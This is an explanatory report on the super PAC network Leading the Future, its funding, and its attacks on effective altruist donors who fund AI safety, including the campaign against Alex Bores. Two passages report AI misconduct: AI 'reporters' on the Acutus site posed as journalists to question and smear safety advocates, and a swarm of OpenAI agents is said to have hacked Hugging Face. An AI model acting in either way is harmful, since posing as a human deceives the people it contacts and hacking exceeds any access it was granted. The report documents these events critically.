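# Leading the Future's attacks on effective altruist funding of AI safety

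## Who is Leading the Future, and whom does it attack?

Leading the Future is a network of American political groups that works to elect politicians who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence and defeat those who want stricter rules. It launched on 25 August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors. Its leaders and allies argue that the campaign for stricter AI rules is driven by a few rich donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The donor they name most often is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Safety advocates make a similar complaint about Leading the Future, and each side accuses the other of hiding its money.

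A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on elections, so long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. A 501(c)(4), named after a clause of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit that may do some political work without telling the public who paid for it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls election spending by groups that do not disclose its sources "dark money". Such a nonprofit can even run advertisements about a particular candidate's record on AI. The news site NOTUS explains that if an advertisement avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the group has to report only a yearly total of what it raised to the tax authorities.

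Leading the Future has a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI alongside its super PACs. Its main opponent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that passes money to three super PACs, and its main known donor is the AI company Anthropic. Because both sides use a 501(c)(4), each can truthfully say that the other has donors it does not name.

### The network and its money

Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, which raises money and runs digital campaigns for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. From the start, they presented the venture as a response to an enemy. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes them warning of "a vast force" that wants to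 slow AI down and saying their own network would be "the counterforce".

Leading the Future gives most of what it pays out to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that each had received $20 million of the roughly $52 million Leading the Future had disbursed by early November 2026. In advertisements that didn't mention AI, Koltai found Think Big recommending a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and American Mission praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

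Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and rewarding friends or possible friends in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors, and Vlasto has been its spokesman. Such a fund can deter legislators even when it isn't spent, since those who remember Brown's defeat may decide that regulation is not worth the risk. Leading the Future has done little direct punishing. According to Citation Needed's campaign-money tracker, *Leading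 the Future*, all of the network's spending against candidates went against one man, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on the safety of frontier AI models.

The network mainly wants preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. The launch announcement, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described the aim more broadly as opposing efforts it said were "unduly constraining or delaying" AI development. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported that three months later the network began a $10 million campaign for a single national policy to replace what the industry calls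 a patchwork of state laws.

NOTUS calls the network's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws. That description fits the 2025 campaign well but fits 2026 less neatly, because by that summer Build American AI had endorsed an Illinois safety bill and Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor. Still, the network kept its larger aim. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) describes how Build American AI used advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard so that states would not write their own.

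The network announced itself with "more than $100 million" already committed, which may differ from the amount it has received. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to the end of 2025, shows that the super PAC received $50.3 million and paid out $11.0 million. Another $25 million arrived in February 2026. The following list of named donors to the network's super PACs draws on that filing and on records that NOTUS and Citation Needed collected.

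| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, credited half each to its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 |
| Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $12.5 million each | Leading the Future | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each | Leading the Future | $25 million | February 2026 |
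| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 | October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company of the investor Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 | By end of 2025 |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 | August 2025 |

These gifts add up to just under $76 million, nearly all of it from donors associated with Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI. The network has claimed much larger totals. It told reporters that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by its next quarterly filing it was claiming more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported. Koltai also gives $125 million, citing FEC records, but that figure seems to count the Andreessen Horowitz money twice. The FEC form lists the firm's gift once under its own name and again under the names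 of its two founders, to whom the form attributes it.

Some of the gap between Leading the Future's claims and its filings may be money it never received. It had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they gave only the first $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Build American AI probably explains more of it. The nonprofit runs issue advertisements and builds lists of supporters, and its executive director is Nathan Leamer, a former adviser to the Republican communications regulator Ajit Pai. It had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future cannot have supplied most of that, because its payments other than the $40 million it gave to Think Big and American Mission total only about $12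 million. On these figures, at least three quarters of the nonprofit's cash came from other sources, which the law does not require it to disclose.

### OpenAI's disputed part

Brockman is OpenAI's president, and some people who work on AI policy in Washington say that congressional staff treat Leading the Future's wishes as the company's own. OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), writing that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It also criticised astroturfing, meaning paid advocacy made to look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. At least one OpenAI researcher took this criticism as a rebuke to the network.

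The statement left out Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist took part in the early conversations that led to the network, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter by a sharp critic of OpenAI. Lehane had also worked on Fairshake with Vlasto. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to lead the new network, and that neither organisation denied this when asked. OpenAI says the founders consulted Lehane at the beginning and that he is not involved now. Lehane has said that he dislikes some of the network's tactics.

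The text messages that Leamer sent to Transformer in May 2026 are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. He wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run the super PAC that funds his group. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

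Federal filings cannot settle whether OpenAI has funded the network. They show no gift from OpenAI to the super PACs, which gives the company's account some support, but they do not cover donors to Leamer's nonprofit. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's money, which makes up a third of what the super PACs have raised from named donors. Still, the director of an organisation ought to know who funds it, and his remark about funders having a say does not fit well with Hunt's denial. The public evidence supports less than the critics claim but more than the company says. OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors and its head of global affairs helped at the founding, but nobody has produced a record of money from the company itself. OpenAI is also not the only interest involved. Andreessen and Horowitz have given twice as much as the Brockmans, and the network has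 often taken positions close to their firm's.

### The people under attack

Effective altruism began as a way of thinking about charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the movement turned to AI. Many adherents came to think that a sufficiently advanced AI system could destroy humanity unless researchers found ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. Even a small chance of that would outweigh most other problems, if one multiplies the chance by the size of the loss. Some adherents went to work on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the movement has members both in the industry and among those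 who want to regulate it.

Opponents call people who think that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe "doomers", a mostly hostile label that is not specific to effective altruists. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, far more people than the effective altruism movement includes.

The movement matters to AI safety in large part because of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have promised to spend the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes through their foundation, Good Ventures. The grantmaker that advises them grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent in 2017, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for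 Good Ventures", according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It says it changed its name mainly because it was working more with other donors. By its account, its leaders were already debating a new name in February 2025, half a year before Leading the Future existed. This suggests that the change, which came three months after the network's launch, was not an attempt to shake off a political liability.

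The couple's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that the organisation had given away by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). AI is one of many causes it funds. It has also paid for malaria vaccine trials, campaigns against lead poisoning, advocacy for more housing and work on the welfare of farm animals. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, readily acknowledged to Smith that it also funds much of effective altruism's infrastructure.

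Coefficient Giving began making AI grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists its grantees' fields as alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) and governance (the study and design of rules and institutions for AI). One large grantee is Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start and to which it granted $36 million in November 2025. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to Leading the Future, was therefore relying on expertise that Moskovitz's philanthropy had helped to build. Berger told Smith that this sort of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

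Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, just after former OpenAI employees founded the company, and Anthropic executives now favour Coefficient Giving as a channel for their own philanthropy. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Anthropic is OpenAI's closest rival and the main known donor to Public First Action, so the network's allies can describe safety regulation as a commercial interest as well as an ideological one.

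## What did Leading the Future and its allies say about effective altruist money?

Two years before Leading the Future existed, critics were already accusing Moskovitz's philanthropy of quietly steering AI policy, and some of them wanted tougher rules for AI companies. In 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Senator Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

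Federal law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows. The ethics specialists Politico interviewed were troubled that fellows might help write laws in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy had also made large grants to think tanks that advise Congress, including $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

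Two academics, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, argued that talk of extinction was distracting Congress from harms that AI already caused, such as bias. They also thought that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. Those companies included OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those rich companies and spare smaller ones. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied screening fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. But an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

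Politico's reporting showed that Open Philanthropy had money and access in Washington, but not that the fellows took instructions from their funder. Several of the offices said that senators or senior staff made the decisions. When AI investors took up the theme in 2025, they also described a rich network inside Washington, but their complaint was different. The academics had feared that Open Philanthropy would end up shielding OpenAI. The investors' campaign was partly funded by OpenAI's president, and its leaders said the people it targeted were holding back the whole industry.

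### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was a prominent advocate of the newer charge. In November 2025 he argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, paraphrases him as describing a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires, with backers such as Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

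Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Open Philanthropy has given by far the most. She concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no real grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was more fragmented and less sinister. Many entries on the map are university laboratories, small nonprofits or blogs, which may use the same vocabulary without coordinating.

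Sacks went much further than the map does. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show that. Americans' main worries about AI also seem to differ from the donors'. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. If effective altruist money had shaped American opinion as much as Sacks claims, the danger the donors spend most on would probably rank higher.

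Open Philanthropy did not dispute the funding in its reply to Roytburg. Its spokesperson said that technological progress had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson added that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The organisation said it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks.

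### What the network's own people said

Sacks worked for the White House, not Leading the Future, though Quiroz-Gutierrez noted at the launch that the network's positions would mostly match his. The network's leaders were vaguer about their opponents. In their joint statement of August 2025, Vlasto and Moffatt named no donor or movement, but said they were fighting a "vast force" that wanted to keep American workers from benefiting from AI and to "erect a patchwork of regulation".

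Vlasto was a little more specific in an interview for the Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025). He was discussing the pessimistic camp in the AI debate, many of whose members have ties to effective altruism. In the newspaper's paraphrase, he called it a formidable opponent that had spent the past decade building a network of think tanks and policy organisations. Politico had described something similar in 2023, but it named the donor.

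Marc Andreessen, whose firm had helped to fund the network, has been blunter, calling the pessimists' lobbying for regulation "doomer astroturf", according to The Washington Post. The phrase implies that someone is paying for the lobbying, without identifying who. Safety groups do pay for some of their publicity. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has sponsored popular YouTube channels, and the Future of Life Institute runs a fund for people who make videos about AI safety. "Astroturf" is a poor word for this because they have talked about it openly to reporters.

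Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was the first of the network's officials in these public statements to attack particular funders by name. He did so when a reporter asked about his own funders. Around January 2026, after Public First had launched with plans to raise $50 million, as reported in Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*, the news site Transformer looked into the Digital First Project, another organisation Leamer led. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* showed that Digital First was a project of a nonprofit called American Resolve and not a separate legal entity. In both 2022 and 2023, American Resolve paid more than three quarters of the money it spent to Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory.

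Leamer responded that Transformer, its editor and its staff had worked for or taken money from Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He said all three were "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer published the statement and directed readers to a list of its own donors. Leamer did not list who had donated to Digital First, American Resolve or Build American AI.

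He had a point about Transformer's connections. The Tarbell Center publishes it, and readers should know that when deciding how far to trust its coverage of Leading the Future. But the payments to Targeted Victory appear in American Resolve's own tax filings, which anyone can look up, so Transformer's funding has little bearing on whether the story was true. A grant from Open Philanthropy also doesn't show that a publication wants to stop American leadership in AI, and Open Philanthropy doesn't describe its aims that way.

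In spring 2026 Leamer took the argument to a larger audience through Lydia Moynihan, a columnist at the *New York Post*. He told her, in a remark quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting AI doomerism without a thought for the consequences. The main consequence, he said, was that America would fall behind in the global AI race. Moynihan also cited a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which put Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving at the centre of a tight circle of donors. Pixel Envy, a blog critical of both camps, pointed out that she didn't tell her readers who funded Leamer's group.

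Leamer also made attacks unrelated to effective altruism. When Senator Bernie Sanders held an online discussion of existential risk with two American safety advocates and two Chinese AI experts, Leamer wrote on X that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" into his "anti innovation party". The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and an AI safety institute in Beijing. NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* also records that Leamer reposted a comment accusing a senator of endorsing "America's surrender to China". NonZero regards such posts as an attempt to make any call for regulation look unpatriotic. Chinese institutions do operate under the Communist Party, but this does not show that Sanders was acting for them.

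Moffatt, Vlasto and Leamer did not name Moskovitz in any of these interviews, statements and posts. Leamer came closest by naming Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. They may have named him elsewhere, and Vlasto said more once Alex Bores was running for Congress. But the people who focused the accusation on Moskovitz (Weiss-Blatt, Sacks and the Bull Moose Project) were all outside the network. This suited Leading the Future, because its officials could talk about an "ecosystem" while others named the billionaire. There is no evidence that they planned this.

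The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI's leaders and technology investors allied with Trump had accused "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had made a partly similar argument in 2023, but they included OpenAI among the companies that stood to gain.

### Attacks without the network's name on them

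Some attacks on safety groups came from sources that hid their connection with Leading the Future. In February 2026 a "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus emailed PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, he wanted a response to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". In April he wrote to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee, and would accept only written answers. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

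Chen was almost certainly software. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI-text detector, which classed 69 per cent as wholly AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly so, and three articles as human work. Such detectors can be wrong, but Johnston found better evidence in the site's public code, which contained fields for an "AI interviewer" and a button for generating a draft story. Time stamps showed that whoever ran the site typically published an article ten seconds after dealing with the last error flagged by the automated review.

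It was harder to establish who paid for the site, because Acutus named no owner or editor. Johnston noticed that one of the few people sharing its articles was Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, whom Acutus had also quoted as an expert. Much of the coverage favoured industries and causes on Novus's client list, which also included Targeted Victory. Johnston inferred from this that Leading the Future might be using Acutus. He qualified the conclusion with "If I'm right", and sharing a public relations firm does not prove payment. Only about 15 per cent of the articles dealt with AI. Others promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican candidates for the Senate, so Acutus looks more like a service for many clients than something Leading the Future built.

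Leading the Future's answer confirmed part of the inference. In a post that Obsolete quotes, the network said that it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but added, "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended its dealings with that vendor. Nobody has shown that the network chose the targets or knew about the fake reporter, and PauseAI went beyond the evidence when it wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI.

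Soon afterwards, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI with two anonymous X accounts, "Doomers are dumb", which mocked critics of the industry, and "John Doomer", which posed as an extreme opponent of AI. One of John Doomer's posts showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", and another compared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a caterpillar that murders insects. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that almost everyone who spread the accounts' material was affiliated with the network, and names Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon among those who spread it.

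The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, interpreted the posts as "false-flag calls for violence", but some of them look more like parody. For instance, the John Doomer account boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. It is hard to tell from the posts alone whether the account's makers meant it to pass as real.

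The link to the network is firmer here than it was for Acutus. In early June 2026, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several of the accounts, Transformer reported. This was the second time in about six weeks that part of the network had blamed a contractor for covert work against its critics.

That explanation may be true, since political groups hire many firms, and some of those firms hire others. But Lorenz had also uncovered a campaign in which Build American AI, through a marketing agency, offered influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The agency told her that it reported directly to Vlasto, one of the two men who run the network. If so, he was closely supervising at least one of the network's contractors that spring. He may have known nothing about the work of the others, but that would be a little surprising.

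Most of what the public knows about these channels comes from people the network and its allies were attacking. Transformer is one of the institutions that Leamer accused of a crusade. The Midas Project is a persistent critic of OpenAI, and Johnston says an anonymous account targeted him personally with AI-generated posts. One reader complained under his exposé of Acutus, an anonymous website, that the publication carrying it did not name its own author or funders on its "about" page. The most important findings do not depend on trusting Transformer or the Midas Project, because the network conceded that its vendors were involved.

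The covert material also differed from the public argument about money. Johnston summarises Acutus's articles on AI as casting doubt on Anthropic, criticising states that regulate the technology, and blaming journalists and grassroots organisers for violence against OpenAI. He does not list effective altruist donors among the themes.

### From the attack on Altman's home to the Pentagon

The violence was an attack on Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". They had some basis for this, since a Substack account in the name of the alleged attacker had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. This suggests that the suspect knew the case for AI catastrophe, but it doesn't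 show that the book or any safety group encouraged him to attack anyone. Acutus nonetheless quickly condemned PauseAI and wrote of "anti-technology extremism".

The accusation looked worse for the network after Lorenz and Johnston published their findings. The John Doomer account had posted its picture of the rifle two weeks before the attack. If this was one of the accounts that Build American AI admitted to, a contractor for the network had been producing the same kind of language that people associated with the network then blamed on the safety movement.

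By September 2026 hostility to effective altruism had become a theme of the Trump administration. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in the middle of that month. Forlini also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the American armed forces. Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". These officials attacked the movement's beliefs, whereas Sacks had mainly attacked its funding.

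The posts came at a difficult moment for opponents of regulation. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just warned loudly about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. Ridiculing a small movement is easier than arguing with the heads of the two leading companies. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left and their average age was 32, which helps explain why a Republican administration might target them.

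Leading the Future had some contact with the White House. Transformer noted that Leamer was reportedly there shortly before Trump publicly endorsed preemption in November 2025. But no public evidence connects the network with the administration's posts, and officials who already disliked effective altruism did not need a super PAC to prompt them.

The charge kept spreading through the autumn. In October, Wang (2026) wrote in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the conservative student paper *The Stanford Review*, that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Some of Trump's allies suspected people in their own camp too. More than 60 figures loyal to the president, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking him to have the most powerful new models examined before release.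 Effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, as the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* recounts, and some on the right therefore wondered whether the group was also astroturf. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier, wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" and claimed that somebody had packaged a regulatory programme to sell to conservatives.

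## How was the charge used against Alex Bores, and did it work?

The network's leaders made the charge most openly against Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. Bores spent nearly a decade in the technology industry, part of it at the data-analysis company Palantir, before winning his seat in 2022. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary, on 23 June 2026, was almost certain to go to Congress.

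Earlier in 2025, Bores had steered the RAISE Act through the state legislature. The act requires the largest AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse of their systems. It covers "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). The bill that the legislature passed also banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill, and he dropped a requirement for outside safety audits, which he says the industry refused to accept. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a modified version in December.

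Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores as the network's first target on 17 November 2025. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), they accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an article for *The Nation*, Bores recalls that the network first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later said it would spend at least $10 million. He also says its founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

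The network probably cared more about making an example of Bores than about the seat. His main rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so beating Bores was unlikely to send an opponent of AI regulation to Congress. Molly White, who runs the campaign-money tracker Tech Influence Watch, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law anyway. She thinks the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates deciding what to say about regulation.

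### What reporters heard and what voters saw

Vlasto changed his account of who was behind Bores as the race went on. In a January 2026 statement printed in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, he said that Bores was pushing legislation to appease "his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that by May he was calling Bores "bought and sold" by Anthropic and its backers, including the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, as well as by "the Effective Altruist community" and fringe technology groups with undisclosed donors. In June he told Brown and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, but he did not mention effective altruists.

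Vlasto claimed in May and June that the network had been saying this since "day one". But in its November and January statements, as the press reported them, the network accused Bores of ideology and didn't mention Anthropic. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action only around February, when one of that group's super PACs announced its support for Bores. After that, Vlasto could present Bores as the candidate of a rival company, which is easier to explain than an accusation about effective altruism.

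Voters heard mostly about subjects other than effective altruist funding. Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 on a first advertisement in December and $326,000 on a second in January. The second, which became the best known, said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, and "powering their deportations". Democrats in Manhattan were angry about immigration raids, and Bores himself had called for abolishing ICE.

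Bores's campaign sent Think Big and the television stations a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement "false and defamatory". He worked at Palantir while it held a contract with ICE, but said he had never worked on that contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department project. He also said he quit over the company's work for ICE, although City & State noted that the controversy had begun well before he left. The advertisement therefore presented an overlap in dates as personal involvement, for which the network offered no public evidence. Vlasto did not withdraw the advertisement, and demanded that Bores disclose all his work for Palantir and what it had paid him.

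Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, not to Think Big.

The word "doomer" may have reached some voters by mail. In a passage quoted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Bores campaign joked that the network had taken grievances from "the absolute deepest crevices of tech Twitter" and mailed them to people who had never heard the word "doomer". The campaign also mocked the network for trying out the phrase "effective accelerationism", the name of a movement for faster technological progress, on Upper East Side Democrats. This comic account comes from the target of the mailers and does not reproduce any of them. It suggests that some of the network's vocabulary reached voters, but does not show how often or in what words.

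People who followed the race also disagree about how much the network told voters about AI. The same forum post says the network's attack ads avoided mentioning Bores's support for AI safety because the network's own position was unpopular. But Nguyen reports that some mailers and ads called him anti-AI and highlighted that he wrote the RAISE Act.

The accusation about money did reach television. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a June debate were about Bores, and that in one of them Think Big said he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Vlasto had used the same phrase with a reporter, but in the advertisement, as Fortune described it, Think Big attacked corporations, not effective altruists. Democratic primary voters could dislike the alleged corporate ties without knowing anything about effective altruism.

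The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing its "MAGA warrior" advertisement in Texas. That advertisement also didn't discuss AI directly, and its closest reference was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". Bores predicted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), before the advertisements appeared, that they would have little to do with policy.

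Some of Bores's rivals took up the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and suggested on X that bots and fake accounts were promoting him. Nguyen (2026) writes in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* that Politico then verified at least eight new accounts posting in Bores's favour and found signs of a link to Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. The network was therefore not the only side in the race accused of astroturfing.

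### How Bores answered

Bores used the attacks to promote himself. In a remark quoted by Common Dreams, he said that if the industry feared regulation by people who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves." He sarcastically thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI. In *The Nation*, he called its spending "a credential" and recalled Franklin Roosevelt's remark that he welcomed the hatred of the rich.

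Bores was less direct about who was helping him. At the debate he said he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors", which attacked the network's donors but did not answer the point about his own supporters. According to Nguyen, his campaign carefully avoided talking about the super PACs aligned with Anthropic, with which it could not legally coordinate. He replied most fully in June, when he said the contest was not between two companies but "one ideology versus another", with one side wanting to regulate the powerful and the other not. The network had been calling him ideological since November, and by June he was willing to accept the word.

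Effective altruists did support him. Another appeal on the movement's forum, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, drew a comment praising the "EA-minded staff" around him. But the appeal's writer stressed that the post did not represent the movement's views, and individual donors to a campaign face legal limits that super PACs do not.

### The money on each side

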